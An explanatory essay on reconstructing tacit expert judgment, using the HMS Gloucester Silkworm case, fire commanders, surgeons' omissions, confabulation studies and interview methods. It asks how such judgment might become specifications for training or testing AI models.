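# Reconstructing tacit expert judgment after the fact as a source of specifications for AI

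## What is tacit expert judgment, and why try to turn it into a specification?

Tacit expert judgment is the ability to make reliably sound decisions in one's own line of work without being able to fully explain the basis for them. Psychologists have studied it mostly in jobs that require quick decisions, such as firefighting, intensive care and naval air defence. It matters to developers of artificial intelligence because they often want a system to judge as a good practitioner would, but practitioners can give their verdicts far more easily than their reasons. One naval case illustrates most of the difficulties.

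In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting the American battleship USS Missouri off the coast of Kuwait. Michael Riley, an officer on the Gloucester, was watching the radar. American A-6 attack aircraft returning from raids often flew straight over the ship, and often had their identification systems switched off. Riley was worried about a nearby Iraqi site for Silkworm anti-ship missiles. As the psychologist Gary Klein tells it in *Seeing What Others Don't* (2013), when a new blip appeared, Riley immediately took it for a Silkworm and thought he had about a minute to live. A second radar, of a different type, put the contact at around 1,000 feet (an A-6 would have been at 2,000 to 3,000), and Riley ordered the crew to shoot it down. He was right that it was a Silkworm. The citation for the captain's Distinguished Service Cross, in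 The Gazette, the British government's official journal, includes the destruction of a Silkworm in flight.

(The date sometimes is. Klein puts the incident in 1990, and so does the newspaper version by Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*. Both also place it in Operation Desert Storm, which began in January 1991.)

Riley said he had seen the contact "accelerating as it came off the coast"; in Connors's version, he said it was travelling faster than the aircraft. British analysts checked the radar recording after the war and found no acceleration. Klein's team, which also interviewed Riley, laid a ruler along the first three blips and found a constant speed. Silkworm missiles and A-6 aircraft are about the same size and fly at about the same speed. Detecting acceleration also takes at least three radar sweeps, but Riley was sure within five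 seconds, really as soon as the blip appeared. Height would have distinguished a missile from an aircraft, but his radar did not measure it. The team spent two hours with him replaying the recording of roughly ten seconds of events and could not explain how he had known. This delighted Riley, who believed he had extrasensory perception.

The next morning a member of the team did. Near the coast, radar reflections from the ground, known as clutter, hide anything in the air, and a contact shows up only once it has flown clear of them. A low flyer takes longer to get clear. The Silkworm flew lower than the A-6s, so its first blip appeared much farther out to sea than any first blip Riley had seen in days of watching A-6s. To someone used to contacts emerging close to the coast, one that first appears far out seems to have covered the distance very fast. That would explain both the alarm and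 the mistaken report of speed. The team put this to Riley in the afternoon, and he "reluctantly agreed".

This explanation may well be right, but it is inferred from a single case, and the team knew the outcome before they began. Riley accepted their answer after hearing it, which is weaker evidence than producing it himself, and Klein describes no test in which Riley watched made-up contacts to see which ones alarmed him. Riley was already worried about the missile site, and a worried officer may find many blips alarming. If some of those had turned out to be A-6s, nobody would have brought the story to a psychologist. Klein (2008) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that three years before the Riley incident, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and destroyed it.

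Retellings of the case tend to omit that the second radar's height reading supported the order to fire, which is a reason anybody could have written down. The only puzzle is how, in the first few seconds, Riley picked out this blip as the one to worry about.

### The terms

Riley had tacit knowledge, which is what a person can reliably do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. Klein described it to Bruce Bower of Science News as "being able to do things without being able to explain how", and gave everyday examples, such as knowing when to make a left turn in traffic.

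The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. In a less quoted passage, he added that police had begun to show witnesses a collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, and that witnesses could communicate much of what they knew by assembling a face from these. They still could not say how they matched a remembered nose to a pictured one, and Polanyi thought that some knowledge would always remain tacit in this way. Someone who wants to recover expert judgment can accept that, because they only need experts to be able to express a good part of their judgment with help.

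A cue is a feature of the situation that a judgment depends on, whether or not the judge is aware of it. Klein's team proposed that Riley's cue was the distance from the coast at which the contact first appeared, but Riley reported that it was speed. Sincere reports of this kind are wrong often enough that psychologists have made them a field of study. Reconstruction is working out after the event which cues and inferences produced a decision. Klein's team worked from Riley's testimony, the recording, and an understanding of what that radar could and could not detect. The testimony was plainly false, but it was still useful because it drew attention to the stretch of water just off the coast.

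A specification is an explicit statement of what a system should do or attend to, precise enough to train or test against. "Raise an alarm when a contact first appears farther out than any returning aircraft has this week" is a specification, though possibly a bad one, because somebody could run it over a month of recordings and count its mistakes. "Look out for contacts that seem wrong" is too vague for that.

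A developer can use such a statement as a training target or as a check. Using it as a target means optimising the model to match it, for instance by rewarding the model whenever its alarms follow the rule. When the statement is a check, the developer tests the model's output or reasoning against it but doesn't optimise the model to pass. For example, the developer might show the finished model pairs of radar tracks that differ only in where the contact first appears, and see whether its answer changes. The rule can be worded identically in both uses, but only training on it gives the model the chance to learn to satisfy it. A developer who starts training on the results of a check can therefore no longer use it as a check.

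### How fire commanders decide

The clutter explanation depends on the idea that Riley had a stored sense of the typical A-6 and noticed a departure from it. This picture of expert decisions predates the case, and Klein (2011) describes its origin in *Insight*, a talk published by the website Edge. In 1984 the US Army Research Institute asked for proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure and uncertainty. Klein's group went and asked firefighters, instead of taking the standard approach of varying the time allowed for a well-understood laboratory task. They did this because, according to the literature they had read, nobody should have been able to make a good decision in less than half an hour, yet people plainly did.

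In an early practice interview, a commander with 16 years in the service told Klein that he could not remember ever making a decision and that he just followed procedures. Klein asked to see the procedure manuals, but there weren't any. "It's not written down," the commander said. "You just know."

Another commander described an ordinary fire in a single-family house. He saw smoke at the back, took it for a kitchen fire, and sent his crew in through the house with a hose. He did not think he had made a decision. Klein asked why he had not kept everyone outside and sprayed water through a back window. The commander explained, with some condescension, that this would drive the fire further into the house, so crews go in and push it out unless something like a neighbouring building could catch. He had chosen between two plans and could give an excellent reason for his choice, but only after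 a naive outsider named the alternative. The group stopped asking about "decisions" and began asking about tough cases.

The recognition-primed decision model came out of a few dozen such interviews. In this model, if the situation looks unfamiliar when the commander arrives, they look for more information and reassess it. Once they recognise the situation, they know which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what one typically does, all without comparing options. If events then go against expectation, the commander takes this as a sign of having misread the situation and reassesses it. Otherwise, they imagine carrying out the typical action in this building with this crew, which Klein calls mental simulation. They go ahead if the action would work, alter it if it would nearly work, and consider the next most typical action if it would fail. They stop at the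 first action that will do, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a fire that shows the role of expectations. A commander reaches a four-storey apartment building and sees nothing at the front. Through a basement window at the side, he sees a burning laundry chute, and he sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. His plan depends on the fire still being low down, but the crew reports that it has already passed the second floor, and smoke is now coming from the eaves. The commander therefore changes his goal from putting out the fire to getting people out. He calls for a second unit and puts everyone on a room-by-room search. They get all the occupants out, but the fire guts the building.

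Mental simulation is clearest in a rescue that partly failed. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and landed on the struts of a road sign, where she lay face down and barely conscious. The commander considered having her lifted to a sitting position and put in the standard rescue harness, but rejected this because his own men were balancing on the same struts. He considered attaching the harness from behind, but pictured how her back would sag. After rejecting a few more options, he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear around the waist. He imagined the rescue from start to finish, found no problems and gave the order. But ladder belts are made to fit a large firefighter in a heavy coat. Even at its tightest, the belt was too loose, and she slid through it, within reach of a ladder crew coming up from below. The commander had considered each option on its own, without comparing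 it with the others, and his simulation was limited by his experience with belts.

In *Naturalistic Decision Making* Klein reports that between 80 and 90 percent of the decisions in the interviews generally fitted the model, and that other researchers have replicated this. That figure is based on commanders' accounts of their own incidents, sometimes given long afterwards, so any errors in those accounts affect it. A 1995 chess study is a more independent test. If experienced people decide by recognition, the first option they think of should usually be a decent one. Klein and three colleagues found that the first moves that occurred to chess players were much better than chance, and others later replicated this too. This is good evidence that recognition produces good options, but it doesn't show which features of the board the players were recognising.

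The model includes "relevant cues" but gives no way to identify them for a given fire or radar screen, and it has this gap wherever one applies it. A developer who accepts every step of the model still does not know what to tell a machine to look at.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The expert's judgment may also not be worth copying. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors of intuitive judgment, introduced Klein's talk on Edge by calling him "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition". By then the two had written *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with both men, presents them as representatives of opposing schools who found a surprising amount of common ground.

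Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting expert judgment. The environment must be regular, with stable relations between cues a person could pick up and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice with reasonably quick and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is no guide to whether these conditions are met, because people feel confident even when neither is.

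Fire commanders meet both conditions. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs of it, and a commander sees many fires and soon learns how each one turned out. Traders who pick individual stocks don't have such reliable signs, because if public information reliably showed which share was about to rise, other people would already have bought it and the price would have moved. Even decades of practice therefore can't teach traders to pick out these shares from public information.

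Plentiful feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Anyone who trained a system on his judgments and scored it against what happened to the patients would have found nothing wrong.

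Riley's case meets the conditions only in part. The environment was regular enough, because the distance at which a low flyer clears the ground clutter depends on geometry and doesn't change from day to day unless the ship or the radar does. He also had a great deal of practice, but with A-6s, and nothing in Klein's account suggests that he had ever watched a Silkworm come in. Days of watching A-6s could teach him only that this contact was not one. To conclude that it was a missile, he presumably relied partly on his worry about the launch site, and then on the height reading. A friendly pilot returning unusually low might well have alarmed him in the same way.

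### What a developer with only the verdicts is missing

Developers of AI models distinguish two kinds of training signal. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer is right, and process supervision trains it on whether each intermediate step is right. If a model makes two mistakes in a long sum and they happen to cancel, it earns full credit under outcome supervision but loses credit for both mistakes under process supervision. Process supervision therefore needs somebody who can say what a correct step looks like. That is tedious but possible in arithmetic, whereas Riley could not give any steps, and the one reason he gave was false.

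Suppose a developer has only his verdicts, with hundreds of radar tracks labelled "aircraft" and one labelled "missile". A model that always answers "aircraft" is right on more than 99 percent of them. If the developer adds simulated missiles to even up the numbers, the model will find something that separates the two groups. It could be the distance at which the contact first appears, but it could equally be the time of day, the stretch of coast the track came from, or a quirk of the simulator. All of these may work equally well on tracks from the same week off the same coast, so the developer can't use the labels to choose among them.

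Then conditions change. The A-6s start returning at 800 feet, or the ship moves to where the land is flat and there is less clutter, or the navy fits a better radar. A model that relied on the time of day now fails, which exposes a flaw it always had. A model that had learned the right cue as a bare number (alarm beyond a certain number of miles) fails too, because that number applied only to one coast and one radar. Somebody who knows that the distance stood in for height can work out the new number, or drop the rule and measure height directly. The expert's verdicts don't contain that knowledge, so there is a practical reason to go back to the expert, or to the recording, and try to recover what the judgment depended on.

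Whether the recovery succeeds is another matter, and here it is easy to slide between three different claims:

1. The cue is what the expert actually used.
2. The cue predicts the right answer.
3. A model gets better when developers train it on the cue or test it against the cue.

Any of them can hold without the others. The typhoid doctor presumably relied on some cue in his patients, but it may have predicted nothing until he touched them. Height predicted the right answer off Kuwait, but Riley cannot have used it in the first five seconds, because his screen did not show it. A cue that the expert used and that predicts the answer may still not improve a model that has already learned it from the data or whose sensors don't register it.

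They also call for different evidence. Showing that Riley used the distance of first appearance would require varying that distance and watching what he did. Showing that it predicts missiles doesn't require Riley, only a good number of tracks whose identity is known. Showing that it helps a model requires building the model with and without it and comparing the two versions under conditions absent from their training data. For the Gloucester, the evidence that Riley used the cue is a plausible reconstruction and his reluctant agreement. The evidence that the cue predicts missiles is some sound geometry and one missile. There is no evidence on whether it would help a model, since Klein's team was trying to explain an officer's judgment and had no model to train.

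## Can experts say which cues they used?

When asked what they reacted to, experts may leave out a cue that mattered or name one that did not. Riley did both when he attributed his alarm to the contact's speed. An expert who has only left out a cue may supply it when an interviewer asks a better question, but one with a false account will probably answer that question falsely too.

### What surgeons leave out

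The best measurements of what experts leave out come from surgery, where experts have to explain their procedures to trainees and researchers can count what they mention. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for describing the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. Each surgeon first described the operation unaided (free recall) and then answered the interviewer's prompts. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to draw up a reference list of 46 steps (14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions).

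While teaching, the experts left out on average 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13 percent of the time. Altogether they covered about 40 percent of the list. In free recall, with no trainee to look after, they covered 44 percent, so the distractions of teaching were probably not the main cause of the omissions. Even with prompting, they covered only 66 percent on average.

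Teachers might also leave things out on purpose, to spare the trainee. In an earlier study of colonoscopy, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues tried to rule this out. They told three surgeons known as outstanding teachers to think out loud and be as thorough as possible for a resident who was only watching. The most thorough surgeon explained how to do 50 percent of the 26 essential steps and mentioned 43 percent of the 16 decision points. The other two explained 30 and 26 percent of the steps.

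Clark and colleagues (2012), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve instructional descriptions of procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons to describe an emergency repair of a leg artery. Those who relied on free recall left out almost 70 percent of what a novice would need, according to the summary by Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*. The cognitive task analysis interview brought out more, but only one surgeon had one, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the surgeon.

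All these percentages depend on reference lists that surgeons also supplied. The colonoscopy list came from the same three surgeons whose omissions it measured, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent gold standard and only one analyst. If every surgeon performs a step without noticing it, the step won't be on any list and its omission won't be counted, so the true omission rate could be higher. It could also be lower, since a surgeon who omits a listed step may do the operation differently.

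Interviewing more experts helps only if they don't all have the same blind spots. The four liver transplant surgeons whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed never contradicted one another, which the researchers suspected was because they all worked at one hospital. The surgeons also struggled to recall particular cases, because the ones in which their expertise had averted a complication hadn't stuck in their memory, so an interviewer who asks for memorable incidents may hear least about cases where the expert's judgment worked best.

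Another problem is that naming a step doesn't identify the cues needed to carry it out. One item on the colonoscopy list reads "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". This tells a trainee to make a decision, but not what too much resistance feels like. The list can still be useful for teaching, because trainees go on to learn the feel of the instrument by using it. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested a cricothyrotomy course that drew on interviews of this kind. But a developer who wants to specify the judgment needs a description of the cue, which the list doesn't give.

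### Confident reasons that are false

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of why one did something. The classic evidence for it is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

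Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One difficult solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. One psychology professor instead reported imagery of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found did not help anyone. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

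Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than remembering how they decided, and that this feels to them like introspection. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files differed in five respects, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would influence them.

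For the applicant's intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials ought to count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were about as low. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so the exact figures mean little. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. The finding that readers and outsiders gave similar answers is better supported, because the two groups agreed closely on all four ratings.

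In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Participants often then had to explain their choice while holding the photograph. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing earrings that only the woman they had rejected was wearing. These explanations were about as specific and certain as those they gave for real choices. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

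Interviewers should establish from records what the expert did before asking why, because an expert asked about a decision they didn't make may still defend it fluently. Fluency is weak evidence that an explanation is true, whether an expert is explaining a decision or a language model is explaining its answer.

None of these people were experts, though, and Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of the real influences turned out to be no more accurate than their subjects' reports. A clinician presumably has a better theory of how to make a diagnosis than a shopper has of how she chooses stockings. Nisbett and Wilson accept this, noting that when clinical psychologists and stockbrokers say how much weight they give each piece of information, their answers match their actual judgments at least to some extent. But Nisbett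 and Wilson attribute the match to training, because these professionals can recite the rules they were taught.

They suggest an easy check, which is to ask the stockbroker what cues the stockbroker at the next desk uses. If that answer predicts the first stockbroker's judgments as well as their own self-report does, the self-report has added nothing. A developer can use the same check on any expert interview. If a colleague who has never seen the case gives the same reasons, the interview has recovered what the profession teaches, which may be good guidance but was already in the textbook.

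### How people catch a ball

Catching a ball is closer to tacit expertise than choosing stockings is, because people do it reliably and researchers have a good idea which cue they use. The cue is the angle at which the catcher looks up at the ball. Suppose a ball leaves the thrower's hand at eye height and is on course to hit the catcher in the eye. If we ignore air resistance, the tangent of the angle of gaze is gt/2v, where g is gravitational acceleration, t is the time since the throw and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore grows steadily, and the angle keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the catch, even while the ball is coming down. The angle rises and then falls if the ball is going to drop short, and rises faster and faster towards the end if the ball is going overhead.

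People catch a ball by running at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze up to the ball rising at a decreasing rate. If the angle starts to fall, they speed up towards the ball, and if it starts to rise too quickly, they slow down or back away. They reach the right place at the same time as the ball without working out where that place is.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and got its use wrong. The others either credited "experience" or said that they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight and judged from its position. Fielders can't be using the highest point, because they set off in the right direction before the ball reaches it, and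 someone standing in the ball's path can't see when it gets there, since their gaze keeps rising.

The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 other people and asked how it would change during various throws. Nearly everyone was right about balls that dropped short. For the ball caught at eye level, the average accuracy score was 28 percent, and most people thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and the skilled players among them did no better than the rest.

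In a final experiment, nine people caught real balls while attending to their gaze. Immediately after each throw, they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Film showed that it had risen throughout. For the catch nearest to eye level, only one of the nine picked the right description. Six said their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, an understandable mistake because the rise is slow by the end. The other two said it had dropped dramatically at the last moment. When the participants had imagined the throws beforehand, the better players had been more confident but no more accurate.

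Reed and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that catchers use some other cue, which they could have reported if asked about it. The first is that the gaze theory explains 99 percent of the variance in the catching data. The second is that any rival cue would have to track the angle so closely that someone aware of it could easily work out what the angle was doing. The first reason is stronger, since people often fail to draw easy inferences.

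A robot that followed the catchers' own account, running so that its gaze went up and then down, would never catch a ball. The strategy people actually use can be learned without their testimony. Reed and colleagues describe a neural network that took the changing angle of gaze as input and produced forward or backward acceleration as output. Its makers kept the versions that got closest to the ball and bred new ones from them. After about 50 rounds the network had found the same strategy as people, although its makers had already chosen the right cue for it.

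### Reporting thoughts and giving reasons

Herbert Simon thought psychologists had become too suspicious of what people say about their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argue that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, but go wrong when asked about something they never attended to. What a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and putting it into words takes little extra work. For anything else, the person has to infer an answer.

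By this standard, many of the questions in the research that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were unanswerable. In one experiment, people took a series of electric shocks and an interviewer then asked why they had taken more than average. They had not been comparing themselves with the average at the time, so they had no memory to consult. Maier's results also look different by this standard, because the people who did not report his hint were those who reached the solution in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned it. When people state their thoughts as they work, their words and actions agree closely. In one card-sorting experiment, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

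The ball-catching results are harder to explain this way, because those participants were reporting on a single catch moments after making it, and had been trying to attend to their gaze. Ericsson and Simon warn that ready-made answers encourage guessing, which may partly explain the results. A strong theory may also override even a fresh memory.

They also describe a boy playing a wheel of fortune on which different patterns signalled a win or a loss. He had learned to anticipate the result but said he did not know how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description. An interviewer can't easily tell whether further questions will bring out a forgotten step, as they did with the surgeons, or an invented one. Sullivan and colleagues had some protection against invention in the cricothyrotomy study because they scored answers against a list from other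 surgeons, though this would not have caught a false belief shared by the whole profession.

### Explaining can change the judgment

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Simply thinking aloud slowed people down but had no detectable average effect on how well they did, though there are exceptions, including simple addition and choices between gambles. Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing generally improved their performance.

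Even when explaining a judgment improves it, the original may be harder to recover, because the expert may have switched to different cues. Ericsson and Simon cite an unpublished study in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgments. Those who had to explain themselves in the second round took two or three times as long. A statistical model of how they weighed the evidence in one round also fit the other round less well than it did for colleagues who worked silently in both.

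Explaining can also make a judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated 0.55 with that ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam.

Something similar happens with faces, Polanyi's standard example of tacit knowledge. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber in words were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment across many laboratories in a *Registered Replication Report* and confirmed the effect, though it was smaller. The drop was 4 points when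 people wrote the description straight after the video and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later. Ericsson (2002) attributes the effect to the kind of description the experimenters demanded, in contrast to procedures that let people voice their thoughts freely.

Jam tasters and eyewitnesses are not experts, so a radar officer would not necessarily lose 16 points. But if a developer collects verdicts and reasons in the same sitting, explaining the verdicts may change them, and it takes little effort to have experts record their judgments before anyone asks for an explanation.

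### What half a second leaves behind

Ericsson and Simon estimate roughly that recognising something familiar may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, while following an association from one memory to another takes at least several hundred milliseconds per step. A half-second decision therefore leaves time for one recognition and perhaps one association. In their theory, the intermediate stages of recognition never enter short-term memory, so the expert becomes aware of the result, such as "missile" or "this patient is in trouble", but not of the features that produced it. With practice, steps that a novice goes through consciously also become automatic, and the expert can no longer report them.

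This suggests that interviews will capture some parts of the recognition-primed decision model much better than others. The commander who thought of the ladder belt had considered several options one after another, and he could say what was wrong with each. Imagining a rescue from start to finish takes long enough to leave memories, but recognising the kind of situation, which is the step that relies on cues, may not.

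An expert who decided in half a second may still remember where they were looking, what they had expected to see, and what they noticed in the seconds afterwards. An investigator can use these memories to choose which part of the scene to examine. But the expert's answer to "What made you think so?" is probably an inference, and the investigator has to test it like anyone else's.

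## How is a split-second decision reconstructed?

The critical decision method is a cognitive task analysis interview that goes over one real incident several times with set questions. Klein's group developed it while studying fire commanders, loosely adapting the critical incident technique that psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. On each pass, the interviewer asks for details the expert may still remember, which narrows down what could have set off the decision.

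The method works worst on the fastest decisions, as its developers admit. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that the cues behind recognition were "particularly difficult" to obtain. Cues came more easily when the expert had time to deliberate.

### One incident, several passes

The interviewer first needs an incident worth about two hours of questions. Klein and MacGregor usually look for one from the previous three months in which someone with less experience might have failed. They also welcome mistakes, which they consider good evidence of how people use what they know. Routine cases are less useful because most trained people can handle them. But choosing incidents this way skews the results. Klein and MacGregor warn that people easily recall vivid events whether or not they are common, and mention that experts enjoy telling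 the stories they are proudest of. A list of cues drawn from memorable fires may therefore omit the ones a commander relies on every week.

Choosing the expert is also hard, because rank and years of service are an imperfect guide to performance and the most senior people may be too busy to take part. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommends establishing proficiency in more than one way, using career history, measured performance and colleagues' ratings.

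The expert first describes the incident from beginning to end. The interviewer mostly listens and asks only for clarification, because other questions could influence what the expert thinks mattered. In some versions of the method, the interviewer then retells the story in the expert's own words, and the expert interrupts to correct it.

The second pass produces a timeline. The interviewer and the expert put events in order, estimate how long each lasted, and note what information the expert had at each point. Klein and MacGregor almost always have the expert draw a map as well. They care more about the order of events than about clock times, and where they can, they check the details against documents such as the fire department's incident report. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), includes in the timeline both physical events,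 such as alarms, and what the person thought and perceived. Separate columns for the two are useful because a log can confirm when an alarm sounded, but only the expert's memory supports the thoughts. The timeline can also rule out cues that appeared after a decision, since they can't have caused it.

On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each point where the expert's understanding changed or where somebody could have acted differently. The interviewer asks fire commanders questions such as what their goal was, what information was available and where it came from, what other options they considered, and how conscious they were of making a decision. Different questions bring out different kinds of knowledge. When asked about cues, one firefighter explained that the colour of smoke indicates how hot a fire is. When asked about similar past incidents, a commander who had ordered a crowd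 to move back recalled a billboard that had crashed into the street once its supports burned away. Changes of goal are especially useful, because the cue that prompted the change probably came shortly before it.

An expert can answer these questions by listing the information that was available without showing that they used it. The last pass partly addresses this by asking "what if" questions. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein's group asked what would have happened if a leader had not taken a particular action, and the answers revealed what the leader had been expecting. The interviewer can also ask how a less experienced officer would have gone wrong, or at what point in their career the expert would not have known what to do. Klein's question about spraying water through the back window worked similarly. But these answers are predictions about the experts themselves or about novices.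 The skilled ball players confidently mispredicted their own gaze, so an expert's claim that grey smoke would have changed their mind is also a hypothesis.

Some of the standard questions are also leading. One of Hoffman's templates tells participants that experts "see meaningful patterns that novices cannot see" and asks for an example, which gives an expert a strong incentive to come up with one. The template then asks whether the expert turned out to be right, and why, so the interviewer at least has something to check.

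### What the interview produces

In one incident in Klein and MacGregor's report, a tanker carrying a full load of jet fuel overturned and caught fire on a highway access ramp during the morning rush hour. A second tanker stood about fifty feet behind it. The chief in command had never dealt with a tanker fire. The account dates from 18 months after the incident.

Interviewers turn an account like this into two main products. The first is a critical cue inventory, which Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, defines as a collection of all the informational and perceptual cues that the interviews pinpoint. The second is a situation awareness record, which follows the expert's cues and goals as the incident develops. If new information makes the existing goals more specific, the analyst records an elaboration. If the expert drops the goals and adopts new ones, the analyst records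 a shift. Arranged as a record of this kind, the chief's account looks like this:

| Moment | Cues | How he understood the situation | Goals and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way | The dispatcher reports a tractor-trailer; black smoke is rising from a different part of the freeway | The fire is not where the dispatcher said | Drive towards the smoke |
| First half-minute at the scene | A tanker on its side, split lengthwise and in flames; a second tanker nearby; the driver says the load is jet fuel | A serious fuel fire, but less likely to explode than if the tanker had split in half | Get people away; correct the address; call for a rescue unit, police and foam |
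| Waiting for foam | The nearest hydrant is some distance away; the flames are intense but going straight up | The fire will not spread much; the danger is that the saddle tanks or other pockets of fuel explode | Set up protective streams of water before anyone advances; have someone check the abandoned cars |
| After the foam arrives | A storm sewer behind him explodes into flame | Burning fuel has entered the sewers, which is more than he can supervise | Call another alarm; put the next chief in charge of the sewers |

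The inventory for this fire would list the position of the smoke, the direction of the split, the driver's information, the shape of the flames and the explosion in the sewer. Anyone standing there could have seen most of these. The chief's expertise lay mainly in interpreting them, so an inventory without the third column would omit much of what the interview was meant to capture.

The lengthwise split is the most interesting cue. The chief said when he saw it he "immediately breathed a sigh of relief". He had never fought a tanker fire, and Klein and MacGregor don't explain how he knew that a lengthwise split was safer or how well he could see the tank through the flames. An interviewer who wanted to use this cue would have to go back and ask him. By the time of the interview, the chief knew that the tanker had not exploded, which may have made his relief easier to remember than any fear.

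None of these cues is a specification yet. To test "flames going straight up", a developer would need to know how far from vertical they can lean, and in what wind. Hoffman gives an example that is much closer to a specification. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that no official procedure would include such a rule, but anyone with a view of the same buildings and a record of departures could work out how often it was right.

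### Replaying the event

A recording can help experts recall details they have forgotten. In *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, White, Braund and colleagues (2018) studied four doctors who led trauma teams at a Canadian hospital. During ten resuscitations, the leader wore glasses that filmed the scene in front of him and recorded his eye movements 50 times a second. Within a week, he watched the video, which marked where he had been looking, and described what he had been thinking. Psychologists call this cued recall. Each debriefing lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ended with a set of standard questions.

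The researchers grouped the doctors' comments into five themes: how they managed logistics, how they handled uncertainty, where they looked, which information they attended to, and how they anticipated problems. Some of the comments explain why a leader did nothing, which would be hard to learn from the video alone. In one case, a neurosurgery resident reported a change in the patient's pupils, which can be a critical sign after a severe head injury. The leader recalled hearing the report and not believing that the change was clinically significant. A model that learned only from the leader's actions would have had trouble determining whether he had dismissed the report or had not heard it.

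All the doctors said the video helped them remember their thoughts more accurately. They may be right, but White and colleagues did not debrief anyone without the video for comparison. Some of the comments also sound more like a viewer's observations than memories. One doctor said that "one of the things I noticed" was how much of the time he spent watching other people do their jobs. This could well be true and useful, but another doctor could have noticed it from the same footage. The test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers would work here too. A colleague who was not at the resuscitation would watch the recording and guess what the leader was thinking.

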